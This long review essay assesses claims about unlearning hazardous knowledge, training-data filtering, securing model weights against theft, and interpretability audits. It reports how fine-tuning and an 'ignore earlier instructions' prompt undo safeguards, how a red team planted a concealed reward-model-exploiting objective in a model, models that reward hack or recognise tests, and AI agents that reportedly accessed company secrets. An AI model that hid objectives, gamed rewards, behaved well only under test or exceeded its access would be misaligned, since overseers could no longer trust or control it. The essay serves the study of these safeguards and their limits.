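Circuit breaking, one of the strongest competing methods, trains small add-ons to redirect the activations that hazardous text produces. It worked well against prompts, but the protection quickly failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. They concluded from earlier studies that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards in at most several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text.

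### What policymakers asked for

Meanwhile, policymakers had heard mainly optimistic claims about unlearning. In May 2024, the interim international AI safety report stated that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones that could help people make weapons. Bogen and colleagues responded that December with a long list of ways unlearning falls short of what policymakers want from it.

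They mainly argue that removing data and suppressing outputs are separate tasks, and neither guarantees the other. Suppression leaves the information in the model, and even after removal the model may work out something similar from what remains. For example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character. A user can also supply missing information in the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been removed.

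They also argue that a model's developer can't control what people do with harmless answers. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic substance may need help with just one innocent-looking step. They therefore consider a general-purpose system that can do "everything but X" an unrealistic goal, and contrast it with a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can't do much else either. They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and say that technical solutions are unlikely to improve significantly soon.

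This is a strong argument against treating unlearning as a guarantee, but a weaker one against using it to reduce risk, since a safeguard that stops most novices can be worth having even if an expert can get around it. The chemistry example is also limited because, as the paper acknowledges, knowing a molecule's formula is far from being able to make it.

### Leaving the material out of training

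Filtering hazardous material out of training data would avoid the need to remove the knowledge from a model later, but many researchers doubted that developers could do it. Deeb and Roger called filtering and retraining "impractical given the size of the pretraining datasets" in October 2024, and in June 2025 Lee and colleagues still considered precise filtering at the necessary scale impractical. Li and colleagues objected that users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Others worried that a model might need to know about dangerous topics to recognise and refuse dangerous requests.

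In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched each document for words that often appear in material on biological threats. If a document contained at least two of them, the filter used a small language model to decide whether to remove it. Over 90% of documents passed the word search and skipped this second check. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, the filter covered over 400 million documents. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the small model's checks used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training.

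A stricter version skipped the second check and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the main training set. Both versions greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the hazardous topics without any observed loss on unrelated tests, such as tests of general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

To measure this, the team had to repair the WMDP test, because a model could score 46% on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. They scored above chance on the ordinary multiple-choice version, where circuit breaking reduced accuracy further. The flaw also means that earlier WMDP scores partly measured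 how well models could exploit clues in the answers.

The filtered models still had less knowledge of the hazardous topics than the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on them. But when the team gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complemented filtering. However, none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

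### What AI companies found

Many leading developers say they filter training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details. Anthropic published the most informative result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared models trained with and without material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose.

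The team describes this as a 33% reduction, because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which it had beaten guessing. Adding a much larger model as a second filtering stage slightly increased the hazardous score. That larger model had been the best at sorting the artificial documents the team used to compare filters, so a good result on such documents doesn't show that a filter will work on real training data.

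One difficulty is that an otherwise harmless document may contain a few hazardous sentences. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models (up to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

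The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Token filtering also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, contrary to the earlier worry that it would make this harder.

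Anthropic nonetheless decided that filtering training data was not the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on the company's safeguards, wrote on X in 2026 that narrow filters had fairly small effects, and that a broad enough filter would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models learn to look things up. The post gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how well the filters worked or how much they reduced the model's scientific ability. A company that hosts its own models can also check prompts and answers, which makes filtering less important than it is for a developer that releases model weights.

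### How long filtering lasts

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) casts some doubt on how well filtering withstands fine-tuning. It also used medicine as a stand-in, and counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens. Applying RMU after filtering raised this to 150,000.

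Their own method leaves documents out and also, every 50 training steps, takes one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts medical text worse. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In their smallest model, the advantage over filtering was only threefold. The model got slightly worse at general text and somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

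In absolute terms, this is still little protection. Training on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token. A chip capable of a thousand trillion operations per second, running at 40% of its top speed, would finish in about half a minute.

The 100,000 tokens don't necessarily contradict the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, because the two tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper. A model can probably get better at this quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about specific facts. Their models were also almost seven times as large, and their topic was much narrower than medicine. The factual test is closer to what matters for safety, but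 their attack on the filtered models took only about 17 hours on two chips, so it doesn't show what a well-funded group could do.

### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues found a way to make unlearning more durable. They suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model and then trained a fresh model to imitate it. This process, called distillation, copies a model's behavior but not everything hidden in its weights. The new model relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the suppressed original, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

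Starting from a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model by shrinking its weights and mixing in random noise, then repairing it through distillation. More damage gave more protection but made the repair take longer. At its strongest, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. These results came from small models trained to forget either Korean or multiplication and division.

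Distillation again slowed relearning when a 2-billion-parameter Google model was tested on the WMDP questions, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly 5%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of distillation they were able to do, which may be right but has not been shown. The method is most attractive to companies that already plan to distil a large model into a cheaper one. For anyone else, it would cost most of what training a new model costs, so they could consider training a new model on filtered data instead.

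*DUET* (2026) used distillation for a simpler purpose, stopping outputs. An instruction placed before each prompt cut a model's score on 500 Harry Potter questions from 40.0 to 4.5, but telling the model to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. When the researchers trained a model to behave as if it had received the instruction, the same request raised its score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This training is useful for a hosted model, but the experiment didn't test what happens when someone retrains the weights.

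### How the claims scored

| Measure | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in a hosted model | Eldan and Russinovich, 2023: fine-tuning can make a model approximately forget Harry Potter | Borne out in a weaker form |
| Suppression in a hosted model | Li and colleagues, 2024: unlearning sharply lowers hazardous scores at little cost to general ability | Borne out |
| Suppression in a hosted model | Li and colleagues, 2024: even a jailbroken model lacks the knowledge | Overturned |
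| Removal that survives tampering | Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024: safeguards in open-weight models can resist tampering | Overturned |
| Removal that survives tampering | Bogen and colleagues, 2024: unlearning is unlikely to improve significantly soon | Borne out in a weaker form |
| Removal that survives tampering | Lee and colleagues, 2025: distillation makes unlearning robust | Undecided |
| Filtering | Deeb and Roger, 2024: filtering and retraining is impractical because the datasets are so large | Overturned |
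| Filtering | Lee and colleagues, 2025: precise filtering at the required scale is impractical | Undecided |
| Filtering | O'Brien and colleagues, 2025: filtering makes open-weight models resistant to tampering | Undecided |

Li and colleagues were considering hosted models, so it would be unfair to fault them for RMU's failure when an attacker has the weights. The jailbreaks do count against them because they need only prompts. Deeb and Roger's retraining test would also overturn the claim that RMU did more than hide the information. The table leaves out the interim safety report's claim because "can help" is too vague for any result to contradict.

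The conclusion about tamper-resistant safeguards applies to the methods of 2024, and a later method may do better. Bogen and colleagues did not define "soon" in their forecast. If it means about two years, the forecast was right about changes to a finished model that take little compute. But distillation, which takes much more compute, was a real improvement in small experiments.

Deeb and Roger were right that retraining an existing model is expensive. But a developer who is about to train a new model anyway only has to pay for the filter, and the size of the dataset turned out to be a small obstacle. Filtering precisely is harder. O'Brien and colleagues filtered successfully for a 6.9-billion-parameter model that they never meant to compete with the best models of its size, while Anthropic's experience suggests that a stronger model may need a filter that also removes useful science. A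 company could settle this by publishing how broader filtering affects both hazardous and ordinary scientific ability in a model close to the frontier. It would need to measure both abilities before and after someone tries to teach the model the removed material.

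## Protecting model weights from theft

A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it. If someone steals the weights, the company can't monitor the stolen copy or take it back. Experts disagree widely about which attackers a company could keep out.

### Why thieves would want the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explained that stealing a model's weights would save a thief the cost of training it. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. For the price of training GPT-4, a thief could therefore have generated over 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. The thief would also need the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), but might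 be able to infer it from the weights.

Weights are easier to protect than a company's other secrets because the files are very large and few people need to read them in full. By contrast, a brief conversation can be enough to pass on a valuable technique, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Protecting weights from theft serves no purpose once a developer has released them openly.

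### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, and identified 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, regular software updates |
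| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | More than one person's approval for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
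| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

The same state can be behind both SL4 and SL5 attacks. RAND's SL4 attackers can run more than 100 such operations a year, while SL5 covers the few operations that matter most to a leading state. A claim that a company can or can't withstand "a state" should therefore specify how high a priority the weights are for that state.

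The lower levels mostly require established good practice. RAND said companies could take some further steps right away, and its newsletter listed three: letting fewer people access the weights, setting up programmes to detect insider threats, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. Experts also agreed strongly on the value of confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even during processing. RAND considered this feasible in the near term, but not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

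The highest levels would take longer. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, RAND suggested that companies might need five years to put the necessary measures in place. These include isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that never lets decrypted weights out. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND defined even SL5 only as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

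### Limiting how fast data can leave

One defence is to cap how fast data can leave the company's network, which works because model weights are large. Copying a terabyte (8 trillion bits) of weights takes about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second, compared with 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The cap gives the company time to notice a theft, though it doesn't block one. If security staff cut the connection after a week, the thief has less than 8% of the file. Smaller models get less protection, since a thief could copy 100 gigabytes in about nine days.

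A chatbot's answers are short, but a large service sends many at once. At roughly five bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 25,000 tokens per second, enough for 500 users who each receive 50. A service with a million simultaneous users would need two gigabits per second, and an intruder could send out a terabyte at that speed in 67 minutes. The company could instead divide its computers into 2,000 groups, each capped at one megabit per second, but stealing a terabyte would then take 93 days only if the intruder were confined to one group.

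Caps are harder to reconcile with training, because researchers move large files and some training runs exchange data between sites. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that is writing a standard for the highest security level, would require companies to make large transfers on physical media if they can't secure the network connections. Its *Open Questions* warns that this could severely limit or rule out training across several sites.

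RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The experts may have disagreed partly because they were imagining different kinds of work, since a cap that would barely affect a small text service could stop a large training run.

A cap also does little about insiders who have the authority to change it. Someone must set the limit, approve exceptions and move the weights when the company opens a new data centre. Others may have physical access to the machines that store the weights. Under RAND's SL4, hardware therefore enforces the limit, so changing a software setting isn't enough to lift it. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that companies should work hard to reduce it.

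### Claims about stopping a determined state

Some of RAND's interviewees claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought that SL3 would be enough against everyone. The pessimists could point to breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, which had all invested heavily in security. States also reuse tools they have already paid to develop, so an attack may cost them much less than a defender would estimate. But a breach somewhere in an organisation doesn't show that the attackers could have taken any file they wanted, especially one that takes weeks to copy.

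A more optimistic view is that state-proof security is a familiar kind of engineering task. This view is more convincing for weights in storage than for weights in constant use. RAND gave it some support by choosing SL5 measures that did not need novel research and were not of unknown feasibility. Sella Nevo, the lead author, later proposed a national effort to reach SL5 (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). However, RAND also wrote that companies would need more research and development before they could serve customers from a model protected at SL5.

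The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* placed most AI companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development, but called the problem tractable with enough investment and government help. That last claim is hard to refute, because any failure could be blamed on too little investment. The SL5 Task Force has a more testable goal, which is to make security against leading states achievable by 2028 or 2029.

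### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

A third kind of claim is an AI company's promise to reach a stated level of security by the time its models reach a stated level of ability. Anthropic made the first such promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before its models became too capable for the previous set. ASL-3 included protection against theft.

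Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024 and activated the protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed them, but could not rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls, several of which closely match the plans. For example, employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically.

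Anthropic also limited outgoing data, but called these controls "preliminary". It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic also promised better protection against more sophisticated insiders.

ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some insiders. It excludes attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic and by about ten other groups with similar resources. Days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state.

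Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so its exclusion of sophisticated insiders applies even to an angry engineer with no experience of espionage. RAND's SL3 explicitly covers disgruntled employees, so Anthropic promised less than SL3 for the insiders closest to the weights. The exclusion limits only what Anthropic promises, so its two-person rule may still stop such an engineer.

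### Later revisions

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it reported that ASL-3 "did prove feasible" at a reasonable cost to the company, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action (Anthropic, 2026). It cited RAND's statement about SL5 as an illustration.

The more immediate change was that SL4 protection, previously one of Anthropic's own commitments, became a recommendation for the whole industry, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 commitment but no longer implied that it would pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new recommendation includes protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive,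 so it sets a higher standard for the industry than ASL-3 set for Anthropic.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but concluded that admitting constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Even SL4 had seemed too low to some people. *The Checklist*, an earlier essay on what success in AI safety would involve, expected ASL-4 to stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A commenter objected that such valuable models could be expected to attract exactly those attacks.

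The new policy replaced some commitments with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One goal was to build a small prototype of its work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. The first phase was to inventory the necessary components and estimate cost and time. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a deadline of 15 May for this phase. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September because it had shifted resources to more general security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

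In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built the prototype, had begun to put controls from the inventory into regular use, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It marked the goal as complete, although it had not focused on the physical controls. The plan to isolate some models doesn't yet contradict the doubts from May, because running finished models in isolation is a smaller task than isolating all of a company's research. Anthropic now aims to complete a "strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027.

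According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. RAND found in 2024 that such frameworks often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Outsiders therefore had little to compare with the security measures the companies later built.

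### Incidents, audits and standards in 2026

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 incident in which a few contractors at outside firms used Anthropic's models without permission, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. It said that nobody had taken any weights. Anthropic responded quickly but was slow to notice the access. A similar delay would matter in a weight theft, because a cap on outgoing data helps only if the company notices the theft in time to stop it.

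*OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents had got into the company's systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Anthropic's security goals now include watching for worrying behaviour by AI insiders as well as human ones.

Audits give outsiders some assurance. Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, and says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design. Under the 2026 policy, a third party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. But an attacker could still steal the weights of a company that follows its procedures perfectly.

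Work on SL5 has moved from a list of measures to a draft standard. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first published in March, sets out 43 controls and prioritizes those for buildings, hardware and staffing that companies must plan years ahead. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

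The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* finds that current commercial AI chips still fall short of what SL5 needs, and the group doesn't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary office networks may be infeasible at the data rates of AI computing.

The US government has also started work on standards. The federal standards agency, NIST (2026), held a workshop in July with talks on the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was open for public comment until 25 September. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the document as analyzing threats and security gaps and making basic recommendations.

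### When failures stay secret

Weight theft is harder to detect than a watermark failure, which anyone with the detector can see. A state that steals a model's weights has good reason to keep the theft secret, and the company may never find out. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The thefts that do become known are probably the least careful ones. RAND counted one leak of a leading model before mid-2024, and arguably a second, and reporters learned of both because the models appeared online.

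How much a lack of reported thefts should lower the estimated chance of theft therefore depends on the thief. Suppose someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a certain company's weights at 30% and thinks one in five such thefts would have become public by now. If no theft has come to light, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. Criminals who demand a ransom or publish what they steal are easier to detect. If nine in ten of their thefts became public, the lack of reports would lower a 30% estimate to about 4%. A clean record would thus support a claim about ASL-3, which mainly concerns criminals and other non-state groups, much better than a claim about SL5. It would support neither if nobody had seriously tried to steal the weights.

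Reporting rules could help. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law treat the theft of a leading model's weights as a critical safety incident. But a company can only report the thefts it discovers. It would reveal more by hiring a skilled outside team to try to extract a dummy file as large as the weights, and publishing how much of it got out before anyone noticed. If the team got the file out, the test would show a real weakness, but if the defenses held, that would be evidence of security only against attackers no better than the team. Testing for SL5 would probably require a government team.

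Changed commitments are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to SL4, its reasons included the difficulty of the measures, a political climate opposed to regulation, and the risk of falling behind less careful competitors. Only the first is about feasibility. When Anthropic postponed the first phase of its prototype in May, it cited a change of priorities, but it also expressed doubt about feasibility in the same update. A company that drops a measure could make its reason clearer by saying which part it tried to build, what that cost, and where it failed.

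### How the claims scored

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| RAND, 2024: SL5 is not currently possible | Borne out |
| RAND, 2024: SL5 measures could take five years to put in place | Undecided |
| Some RAND interviewees, 2024: no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation | Undecided |
| Anthropic, 2023: it will have ASL-3 security in place before its models need it | Borne out in a weaker form |
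| Anthropic, 2025: ASL-3 protects the weights well against most attackers | Undecided |
| Anthropic, until 2026: it will reach about SL4 for more capable models | Undecided |
| Anthropic, May 2026: isolated networks are probably not feasible within one to two years | Undecided |
| SL5 Task Force, 2026: security against leading states is achievable by 2028 or 2029 | Undecided |

RAND's first claim has held up because SL5 depends on hardware that nobody could buy in 2024 and that commercial chips still don't match. Unlike the interviewees' claim, it can be assessed without knowing about any thefts. The interviewees' claim couldn't be confirmed even with that knowledge, because it includes the word "ever".

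Anthropic deserves credit for building its ASL-3 protections before it had established that a model needed them. The verdict is "in a weaker form" because, just before declaring the standard met, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders it promised to stop. The verdict doesn't cover whether the protections work. A single confirmed theft wouldn't refute the 2025 claim, since Anthropic promised only to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts".

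The SL4 promise is classed as undecided because Anthropic withdrew it before anyone could see whether it would succeed. Anthropic's decision not to proceed unilaterally doesn't prove that the measures can't work, so the promise isn't counted as overturned. But if withdrawn promises never count against a company, it can avoid a bad verdict by withdrawing each one before it can be judged.

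## Auditing models by looking inside them

A model that is secure against theft may still be unsafe to use, because training may have given it an aim its developer never intended or knowledge that it reveals only in certain situations. Developers look for such problems mainly by talking to the model, but a deceptive model could pass those tests by behaving well. An interpretability audit looks for hidden aims or knowledge by examining the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

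Researchers have hoped for three results from looking inside models. The first is full understanding, meaning a complete account of how a model produces its answers. The second is useful evidence, which would help an auditor find or explain a particular problem. The third is a reliable guarantee, which would let a developer conclude from a clean audit that the model has no serious hidden problem. The guarantee is especially hard to achieve because an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

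### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A single activation is hard to read because it can rise for several unrelated reasons. Many researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons (the units that produce activations) by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

Suppose a layer has two activations but represents three concepts. Mentioning dogs adds (1, 0) to the activations, mentioning cars adds (−0.5, 0.87), and mentioning music adds (−0.5, −0.87). The first activation responds to all three, so its value means little by itself.

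A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover such combinations, called features, without labels. Its first half turns the activations into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's combination by its strength and adding up the results. Training reduces the sum of the error in the rebuilt activations and a penalty on the total strength. In the example, activations of (−1, 1.74) could come from cars at strength 2, or from dogs at 1, cars at 3 and music at 1, because equal amounts of the three cancel out. The penalty is smaller for the first answer, whose total strength is 2 instead of 5.

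People or other AI models then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that the company had found over 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be only 3%.

A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

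A probe is a simpler tool. To build one for harmful intent, a researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless prompts and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier can be just a weighted sum of the activations. With weights of 2 and −1, activations of (3, 1) score 5 and activations of (1, 3) score −1. Probes need so little compute that they can run alongside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn a reward. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

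Probes test only for what their makers had examples of, which is a problem for an auditor who doesn't know what hidden aim to look for. They can also miss knowledge that is still in the weights, as did the classifier Li and colleagues used to check their unlearning method.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary English. The tool uses two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer receives the activations at a single token and writes a description of under 500 tokens, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. After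 first learning to imitate summaries written by Claude, the pairs scored 0.3–0.4, and this training raised their scores to 0.6–0.8.

This score doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions. Some early runs that skipped the summaries produced garbled text while their scores rose. The finished tool also produces false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Auditors can check a description of the text against the text itself, but they can't check a description of the model's reasoning this way.

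Changing a description can show whether it is related to what the model does next. In one experiment, according to the description, Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which is good evidence that the description captured part of the plan.

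The compute the tool needs limits how widely auditors can use it. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes three million tokens. Other tools need less compute, such as the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) made the lens more reliable by discarding noisy data.

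### Hopes and doubts in 2025

Amodei gave two timelines that people often confuse. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5–10 years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he called an "MRI for AI". He worried that this might be too late, since he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He opposed mandating such scans at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do.

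Google DeepMind had already become less optimistic about the main tool, sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. Because of this and similar work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Neel Nanda, who leads that team, published *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* in May 2025. In it, he criticised the argument, which he had once believed, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems. He first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception, but corrected this because Amodei had not gone that far. He still disagreed with Amodei about how reliable interpretability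 could become, but considered it useful alongside other safeguards.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected to the research programme itself that month, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that people can't expect to explain such systems by working up from their smallest parts. They preferred to start from patterns across the whole network. Their argument is against seeking full understanding from the bottom up, so it is compatible with using probes and other tools that pick out one property at a time.

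By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved in a similar direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues described a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

### Finding a planted objective

To test an audit, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. Marks and colleagues designed a 2025 "auditing game" in which a red team planted a hidden objective in a model and blue teams tried to work out what it was.

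According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the red team trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their mistakes. It first trained the model on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. A blue team might easily notice the preference for chocolate, but to win it had to find the motive behind all the odd behaviour.

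Amodei wrote that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some used interpretability tools productively. However, success in the early versions of the game depended on access to the training data, where an auditor could find the fake documents. An outside auditor may not have that access, and a real model's hidden aim might not come from any particular set of documents.

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that could play it repeatedly. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to finding it. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agents, so the agents may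 succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

The sparse autoencoder in those experiments helped only if its own training data included the fake documents, so it may have worked mostly as a complicated way of searching for them. The 2026 text tool helped even though it learned from general text alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using the tool without access to the model's training data won 12–15% of the time. Agents without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The agents in the 2025 and 2026 experiments differed, so the similar rates of 13% and 12–15% don't mean that the methods are equally good.

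The researchers knew from earlier work that signs of the objective appeared just before the middle of the network, an advantage that an ordinary auditor would lack. When they trained the text tool on a layer two-thirds of the way through, it often described the individual preferences but not their connection to reward models.

### Audits before release

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4's alignment before releasing it in 2025, looking for problems such as hidden goals and excessive flattery. An AI agent that held hundreds of conversations with the model found several of the behaviours described in the system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests. Interpretability became more important in later audits, partly because models had begun to recognise when a scenario was a test, and a model that behaves well only in tests can pass all of them.

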